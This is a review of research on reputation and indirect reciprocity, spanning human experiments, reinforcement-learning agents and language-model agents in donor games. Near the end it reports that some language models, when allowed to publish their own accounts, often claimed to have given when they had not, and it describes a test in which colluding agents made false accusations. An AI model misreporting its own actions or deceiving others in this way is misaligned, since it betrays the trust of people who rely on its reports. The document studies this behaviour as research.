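The models also depend on whether people excuse justified defections, and experiments disagree on this. Wakaba Tateishi and Hirotaka Imada (2026) review them in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*. In a 2001 experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, donors treated defectors the same whether or not they could see whom the defectors had refused. Aljaž Ule and colleagues (2009) let donors pay a small amount for this information. Among donors who helped selectively, about twice as many relied only on the recipient's own acts as used both kinds of information.

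Several later studies found that people consider the earlier recipient mainly when judging a refusal to help. One of them, *Reputation-based cooperation* (2016), by Swakman and colleagues, found that a substantial fraction of participants consistently used this information, but that individuals differed greatly.

Tateishi and Imada suspected that group membership might explain the mixed results. Keeping track of everyone's past recipients is hard, so people might do it only within their own group. They recruited 604 people in Japan and divided them into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant read 16 scenarios covering every combination of the donor's group, the recipient's group, the donor's choice and the recipient's record, which was either good (gave in all of the last five rounds) or bad (gave in none). Participants rated each donor's reputation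 from 0 to 100.

The table shows how much higher donors scored when the recipient was good than when the recipient was bad.

| | Difference in the donor's score | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Donor helped | +4.1 | 2.2 to 6.0 |
| Donor refused | −16.1 | −18.1 to −14.1 |

Participants generally rated helpers as good, whoever received the help. They rated refusing a good recipient as bad and refusing a bad one as roughly neutral. These ratings don't exactly match any of the four common assessment rules. They differ most from stern judging and shunning, because under both rules helping a bad recipient is bad. They fall between image scoring, under which every refusal is bad, and simple standing, under which refusing a bad recipient is good.

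Group membership mattered less than expected. When the donor helped, the effect of the recipient's record was 6.0 points larger if both people belonged to the participant's own group than if both belonged to the other group (95% interval 3.3 to 8.8). The record of somebody who received help must therefore have made little difference among outsiders. When the donor refused, the effect differed between groups by only 1.0 point, and the interval included zero. People thus excused justified refusals, which matter most in the theory, about as readily among outsiders as among insiders.

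This doesn't settle whether people hold the double standard that sustains complete favouritism in Masuda's model. In that model, insiders excuse a member who refuses to help a deserving outsider, but the main comparison here is between donors and recipients from the same group. The groups were also new and trivial, and people may apply different standards when the groups are nationalities or rival neighbourhoods.

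Tateishi and Imada also asked participants whether they would give to each donor, and some of the answers contradicted the ratings. Participants rated donors who refused good recipients as worse than donors who refused bad ones, yet the odds of giving were about three times as high for the donors who refused good recipients. The researchers have no clear explanation, but suggest that people may dislike extreme altruists, such as somebody who gives five times in a row. This fits poorly with another result, that participants were much more willing to give to donors who had helped such altruists than to donors who had helped bad recipients. Perhaps some participants answered as if the question were about the recipient, which would produce both patterns. No money was at stake in these answers, so the test would be worth repeating with real payments.

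### Help in four Colombian communities

Outside the laboratory, people already have reputations and know whom they are helping. In *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024) studied 496 people in four rural communities in Colombia. Each participant saw photographs of the adults in the community and received coins worth about 5 to 8 dollars, which they could keep or give away by placing them on the photographs. In two more games, they could take money from others or pay to reduce what others earned. Nobody learned who had given to them or taken from them. Participants also marked the people they considered especially generous or selfish.

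The researchers estimated how strongly these choices went together, with the following correlations across the communities.

| Pattern | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two people give to each other | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| People give to those they themselves consider generous | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| People whom the community considers generous receive more | 0.50 to 0.66 |

The last row is the evidence for indirect reciprocity, because the estimate accounts for direct exchanges within each pair. Reputation predicted punishment less reliably. People with selfish reputations were more likely to be punished in three communities, but those with generous reputations were no less likely to be punished than others, and in one community they were punished slightly more often.

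These correlations don't show that reputation caused the gifts. Suppose Ann gives to Ben, her cousin and next-door neighbour, and also calls him generous. She may be giving because of his reputation, because they are family, because he has helped her before, or because she sees him every day. Someone with many relatives nearby could receive many coins and favourable ratings because of those ties. The analysis doesn't control for kinship or how far apart people live.

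Adding those controls would help, but it wouldn't show whether reputation causes the help. People may help Ben because he is known to be generous, or his reputation may come from gifts he made to people who now repay him. Need is another possible cause, since many poorer people received coins although they could afford to give little. To separate these causes, researchers would have to change what people hear about a neighbour and see whether they help that neighbour more or less.

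Surveys in Japan have the same difficulty. *Reputation and socio-ecology in humans* (Romano, Giardini and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 7,295 residents of 408 communities, in which people in farming communities cared more about their reputation among fellow members. In a follow-up in 86 communities, strong concern for reputation in farming communities was associated with increased cooperation within the community up to two years later. Because concern for reputation was measured first, it is a more plausible cause of the cooperation. But farmers may depend on their neighbours in ways that other residents don't, for instance when they share irrigation, and this could increase both their concern for reputation and their cooperation.

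### Which choice rules people have faced

Experiments have tested only some of the donor choice rules in the models.

| Donor choice rule | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Discriminator | Donors help recipients with good records more, and some also consider whom the recipient helped or refused |
| In-group bias by label | People favour members of their own group, even when the groups are trivial |
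| In-group bias by reputation | Not tested in these experiments |
| Rank-based donation | Not tested in these experiments |
| Feudal rule | Not tested directly, but the Colombian results count against it |

In the second row, reputation may reduce the bias. Tateishi and Imada cite several experiments in which concern for reputation increased cooperation with outsiders as much as with insiders.

The last three rules depend on how the donor's reputation compares with the recipient's, but these experiments varied only the recipient's. In Colombia, people with more generous reputations tended to give more. Under the feudal rule they should give less, because fewer people rank above them. This is weak evidence against the rule, since the reputations probably reflected how much people usually gave.

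A simple, direct test would show each donor their own reputation score and the recipient's, then let them decide whether to give. If donors with bad reputations helped recipients who also had bad ones, they would be following rank-based donation or in-group bias, because a discriminator would refuse. Pairing donors who have bad reputations with good recipients would then distinguish those two rules, since only rank-based donation would lead them to help. The feudal rule would be identifiable if donors with good reputations refused recipients whose reputations were also good.

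## Experiments with learning agents and language models

In most of the simulations so far, agents changed strategy by copying someone who had earned more, or they inherited a parent's rule. Reinforcement learners change by trial and error. They try different actions and repeat those that have brought them higher rewards. In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, an agent keeps an estimate of the total reward that each action leads to. After every act, it moves the estimate some way towards

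reward now + γ × best estimate for the next situation.

The discount factor γ is the value of a reward one round later, relative to the same reward now. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the estimate. Agents sometimes act at random, because otherwise they might never try a better action.

Learning from one's own rewards can reverse a result that depends on copying neighbours. In the model of local and global reciprocity, an unconditional cooperator earned far more than an ordinary resident but still failed, because its neighbour earned slightly more than it did. If a learner in the resident's place tried helping everyone, its own reward would rise and it would continue, whatever its neighbour earned. The b/c > k rule assumes copying, so it does not apply to such learners.

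Learning agents have difficulty starting to cooperate through reputation, because a good reputation brings no benefit until others respond to it, and they have little reason to respond until reputations predict behaviour. Lin and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues in which Q-learners with public reputations began to cooperate only if some agents followed fixed strategies or if the learners received an extra reward.

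### Gossip with an adjustable reach

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) varied how far opinions travel among learning agents. Each agent has a private opinion of every other agent, between −1 and 1. The opinion moves towards 1 when the agent sees the other behave well and towards −1 when it sees the other behave badly, according to rules that Wu and Silva fixed in advance. Each agent then averages its opinions with those of all agents within a certain distance, the broadcast radius. Agents always report their opinions honestly. At radius 0 they share no opinions, and with an unlimited radius they all end up with the same opinion of each agent.

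In the first game, 15 agents are randomly assigned to three tables of five before every round. Each agent either cooperates with all four tablemates or defects against all of them, and defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. Before acting, an agent sees its own reputation and its opinions of its tablemates. Agents think better of anyone who cooperates, but they think worse of a defector only if they cooperated themselves in that round.

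The second game, Harvest, takes place on a grid where ten agents move around and collect apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and not at all where agents have picked an area bare. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for a while. An observer lowers its rating of an agent that takes one of the last two apples in view, and raises its rating of one that stands beside such an apple and leaves it. If the observer sees no apples, it lowers its rating of every agent in sight. It also lowers its rating of an agent that fires at one in good standing, but not of an agent that fires at one with a bad reputation, since this counts as justified punishment.

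| Outcome after training | No reputations | Radius 0 | Radius 5 | Unlimited radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Almost none | Not reported | About 95% | About 95% |
| Apples per agent | About 50 | Over 110 | More than at radius 0 | Most |
| Average time-step at which agents collect apples | About 260 | Later, but very different between runs | Later still | Latest |
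| Equality of harvests | High | High | High | Lower |
| Time-outs from the beam | Most | Few | Few | Slightly more than at radius 0 or 5 |

An episode of Harvest has 1,000 time-steps, so an agent that collected apples at a steady rate would have an average collection time of 500. An average of 260 means that agents took most of their apples early and then ran short.

Reach made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma. A radius of 10 gave about the same cooperation as the other two, and with an unlimited radius agents learned more slowly and their results varied more. Wu and Silva suggest that agents at constantly changing tables soon see most of the others for themselves. Any two agents share a table about once every three or four rounds, so gossip has little to add. (The paper doesn't explain what distance means between agents that have no positions.)

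In Harvest, wider gossip led to larger and more sustainable harvests but a less equal division of them. Wu and Silva suspect that when everyone knows about an agent's bad reputation, others keep removing it from the game, and it gets few chances to recover. Gossip within five cells kept most of the gain in sustainability without making the division less equal.

### How much of the incentive comes from the designer

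In both games, an agent learns from the sum of its game reward and its reputation, so it is rewarded for a good reputation even if no other agent treats it better for having one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this bonus alone could account for the cooperation. Among cooperators, an agent that always cooperates earns 2 per round from the game and up to 1 from its reputation, so up to 3 in total. One that always defects earns 3 from the game, but its reputation can fall to −1, which reduces its total to 2.

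The reputation bonus can be far larger than the game reward in Harvest because agents receive it at every time-step. A reputation of 1 throughout an episode would add 1,000 points, about nine times what an agent gets from 110 apples. Wu and Silva count apples separately from the bonus, so the increase in apples is real. But agents may have left apples on the trees mainly because the designers rewarded them for doing so.

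The broadcast radius also changes the size of this reward. Even at radius 0, an agent's reputation is the average of everyone's opinions. Suppose two agents repeatedly see Ann strip an area bare and the other seven never see her. At radius 0, the two come to rate her −1 and the seven stay at 0, so her reputation falls only to about −0.22. With an unlimited radius, the seven hear about her and her reputation falls towards −1. Some of the benefit of wider gossip in Harvest may therefore come from a heavier penalty rather than from better-informed partners.

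A simple experiment could separate the effect of rewarding agents for their own reputation from the effect of how others treat them. Agents would still see each other's reputations, but their own would no longer count towards their reward. Any cooperation that remained would have to come from how others treated them.

### Learning how to judge

Wu and Silva decided what counts as good behaviour. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents learn this for themselves. In their method, LR2, each agent has four fixed neighbours on a grid. It learns one rule for whether to cooperate with them and another for how to judge them. Reputations range from 0 to 1, and an agent's reward is

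payoff × [β + (1 − β) × reputation].

Suppose that β is 0.5, that cooperating with a cooperator earns 1, and that defecting against one earns 1.5. With four cooperating neighbours, a cooperator with a perfect reputation gets 4, and a defector with the worst reputation gets 6 × 0.5 = 3. If the neighbours instead gave good reputations to defectors and bad ones to cooperators, a defector would get 6 and a cooperator 2.

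The method does not specify which of the two an agent's neighbours should reward. But each agent learns its judgements from its own later payoffs, and it earns more when its neighbours cooperate, so it has a reason to reward cooperation. The formula works less well when payoffs are negative. A cooperator that loses 1 to each of four defectors gets −4 with a perfect reputation but only −2 with the worst one.

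Ren and colleagues found that LR2 increased cooperation in several kinds of game, partly because it changed rewards and partly because cooperators formed clusters. Disagreement between neighbours about an agent could help or harm cooperation, depending on how tempting it was to defect.

LR2 agents don't pass their judgements on to anyone further away. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added gossip. Its ten agents, which use a method called COOPER, play with random partners but exchange opinions along a fixed social network. Agents get no reward for a good reputation itself, so they have to learn its value from the game.

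Song and colleagues report that cooperation and a shared way of judging emerged together on several types of network. The training design contributed to this result, because it penalises an agent for opinions that differ from the average among its contacts. This penalty encourages the kind of agreement that discriminators needed in the mathematical model of gossip.

### Learners on a grid

In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) also gave each agent four fixed neighbours, but the only role of reputation is to change the agent's own reward. Cooperating raises an agent's reputation by 1 point and defecting lowers it by 1, on a scale from 0 to 100. The reward is

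(1 − β) × payoff + β × reputation,

with both parts rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent knows only its own last action, so it can't respond to a neighbour's reputation at all.

Cooperation increased with β, which is unsurprising because β is the weight of a bonus for having cooperated. A calculation that is not in the paper gives a rough idea of how large β must be. Suppose all four neighbours cooperate and defecting against a cooperator earns 1.05 instead of 1. Defecting then raises the rescaled payoff by about 0.048 for one round. Cooperating leaves the agent's reputation 2 points higher than defecting would, which is worth 0.02 in every later round, or 0.02/(1 − γ) in total. Cooperating is better if β is above about 49% when γ = 0.6, but only about 11% when γ = 0.95.

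This fits the finding that reputation had more effect when agents gave more weight to the future. The calculation doesn't explain why the effect disappeared when γ was very close to 1. Du and colleagues think expectations about the distant future hid the immediate advantage of a better reputation at those values. Reputation also had no effect when agents learned extremely slowly.

Clusters of cooperators were less compact than in models where agents copy their neighbours, and small groups of defectors often survived among them.

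In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, each agent's reward combined payoff and reputation. When reputation made up 60% of the reward, about 60% of agents cooperated, and cooperators with good reputations alternated with defectors with bad ones in a near-checkerboard pattern. When reputation made up 90%, nearly all agents cooperated.

Copying would break up a checkerboard of cooperators and defectors, because neighbours earn different amounts and the one that earned less would switch, but learners can maintain the pattern. In the paper's example, a defector with four cooperating neighbours would lose 0.8 in the current round by cooperating. The resulting 3-point gain in reputation is worth only about 0.54 at the paper's discount factor of 0.8. A cooperator surrounded by defectors has no reason to change either, since defecting against them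 would earn nothing and would damage its reputation.

The same paper includes a version in which reputation doesn't count towards the reward. Instead, agents experiment more when their reputations are worse than their neighbours' and less when they are better. Cooperation still rose compared with a fixed rate of experimentation, so reputation can help learners on a grid cooperate even when it isn't part of their reward.

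### Working out what a reputation is worth

Lin and colleagues also removed the bonus for reputation, but they studied a single learner among agents that follow fixed rules. Donors can give any amount from 0 to 1, and recipients then report on them. For a slightly larger gift, the learner's payoff changes by roughly

Giving changes the giver's payoff by −c + b × (effect of the gift on the report × effect of the report on reputation × effect of reputation on later gifts), where c is what the giver loses by giving and b is what a recipient gains from a gift.

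Longer chains through other agents add further terms. Glynatsi and colleagues weigh the same cost against the same kind of benefit, but they know the rules that everyone follows, while the learner has to estimate them. It builds a model of each partner from that partner's past acts, replays earlier meetings through these models, and calculates how a small change in each of its own choices would have changed its total reward. Standard methods don't trace these steps, so they have to infer from the rewards alone which of many earlier acts produced them.

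In the main test, one partner gave more when both its own reputation and the recipient's were good, and the other partner never gave. The learner had to learn how much to give and how to report on others. It earned 99% of the reference payoff for full cooperation. LR2 and TD3, a standard method, learned to give almost nothing to anyone. This is a harsh test of LR2, which Ren and colleagues designed for groups in which everyone learns and judges.

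Some of this success came from direct reciprocity, because agents met repeatedly. When each agent gave to every other agent only once, the learner earned 79% of the reference payoff. It still gave according to reputation, but it came to report the same thing about other agents whatever they had done.

The method also worked in larger groups. Against agents that used stern judging, the learner earned 93% to 95% of the reference payoff in populations of 5 to 30.

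Many simpler populations were not a proper test of the method. Against some communities that follow leading-eight norms, for example, a learner can do as well as possible by treating everyone alike.

None of the other agents learned, so the result is about a newcomer joining a community that already rewards good reputations. The learners in the study by Anastassacos and colleagues had to create such a community, which is harder.

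### Language models that gossip

Language models have learned from human writing what praise and criticism mean, so they don't have to discover it. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested them in donor games in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vallinder and Hughes's agents evolved cooperation over successive generations, but only from favourable starting conditions.

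Zhu and colleagues built a system called ALIGN, in which nine agents play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 for 36 rounds. One random pair plays each round, and no pair meets twice, which rules out direct reciprocity. Each agent is a donor four times. Agents are instructed to maximise their own long-term payoff. After each round, the recipient chooses one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and writes a message about the donor that all agents can read in later rounds.

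Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents if the game has no known end and γb is at least c. If everyone knows which round is last, nobody has a reason to give during it, so nobody has a reason to give during the round before, and so on back to the start. The condition on γb is almost the same as qb > c, but with γ, the weight agents put on future rewards, in place of q, the chance that donors know a reputation. Zhu and colleagues used a γ of 0.99, which makes γb 4.95, far above the cost of 1.

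The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs. For all but one column, Zhu and colleagues told agents that the game would go on indefinitely, though every game stopped after 36 rounds.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known end | Signals of 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | Signals of 0 or 1, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 82% | 100% |
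| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 20% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 3% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 87% | 100% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 10% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 26% | 47% |
| **Average** | **6%** | **86%** | **19%** | **43%** | **77%** |

Gossip made a very large difference. The four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models (the first four rows) gave only when, in theory, giving can benefit the giver. GPT-4o Mini gave almost as often when the end of the game was known as when it was not. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may behave differently.

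When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1, average giving fell from 86% to 43%. Most of the drop disappeared once agents had a shared code, with 1 for approval and 0 for a warning. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such signals can't fully replace written gossip, because four models still gave less than they had with messages. But each of these four differences is at most about 1.2 times its standard error, so five runs are too few to confirm them. The other four models gave at least as often with the shared code as with messages. A shared understanding of a signal seems to matter more than how detailed the signal is.

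The agents also coped with some forms of abuse. When one agent always defected, the others gave it less as reports about it accumulated. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and made false accusations against the rest. With most models, the honest majority still earned more than these two.

Letting donors publish their own accounts of what they had done reduced the average rate of giving more, from 86% to 58%. LLaMA 4 Maverick's rate fell from 94% to 15% and Qwen3-235B's from 69% to 0%, and both often reported giving when they had not. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 still always gave and always reported truthfully.

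### Choices for designers of multi-agent systems

None of these language-model experiments placed agents in fixed neighbourhoods. Some of the reinforcement learners did have fixed neighbours, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Whom agents play with | Where opinions or reports go | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip Agents, prisoner's dilemma | Random tablemates | Agents within the radius | Tablemates, by a fixed rule |
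| Gossip Agents, Harvest | Whoever is nearby as agents move | Agents within the radius | Agents that see the act, by a fixed rule |
| LR2 | Four fixed neighbours | Neighbours | Neighbours, by a learned rule |
| Du and colleagues | Four fixed neighbours | Nowhere | The program, by a fixed rule |
| COOPER | Random partners | Contacts in a fixed network | Partners, by a learned rule |
| Reciprocity Gradient | Random partners | Everyone | Recipients |
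| ALIGN | Random partners, never the same one twice | Everyone | Recipients, in their own words |

Agents with fixed neighbours had to treat all four alike, as people did in most of the network experiments.

A designer has to decide **how widely agents should share reputations**. Wu and Silva's two games suggest that this matters less when agents often observe each other directly. Where they don't, as in Harvest, wider gossip can raise total output but can also make it harder for an agent with a bad reputation to recover. Sending every report to everyone also becomes impractical in large populations. For ALIGN, Zhu and colleagues propose storing all messages in one place and retrieving only those about the current partner. In simulations by Podder and colleagues, agents did something similar by questioning a partner's neighbours, and local reputation then worked almost as well as global reputation.

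It also matters who judges. Recipients know what a donor did, but they may have no particular reason to report it honestly. In the proof for ALIGN, a recipient earns the same whether it tells the truth or lies. The results with self-reports suggest that a designer should be careful about giving donors' own accounts as much weight as recipients' reports. Learned judgements can adapt to a new setting, but agents may learn to reward whatever benefits the judge. A fixed rule avoids this problem but could be wrong for the setting.

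These experiments provide the least evidence about rules for choosing recipients. ALIGN's donors can refuse a recipient but can't look for a better one. Agents in Harvest can move away from others or remove them with the beam. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Siyue Ren and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a real choice of partners. In its system, RepuNet, language-model agents use reputation scores to decide which connections to keep. According to Zhu and colleagues, however, RepuNet starts with some altruistic agents, so we can't tell from its results whether purely self-interested agents would choose partners in the same way.

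None of the experiments tested rank-based donation, in-group bias by reputation or the feudal rule, though some learners had enough information to develop them. In Wu and Silva's experiment, for example, an agent sees its own reputation and its opinions of the others at its table. The test for telling these rules apart in people would therefore also work on trained agents, if researchers set the reputations of an agent and its tablemates.
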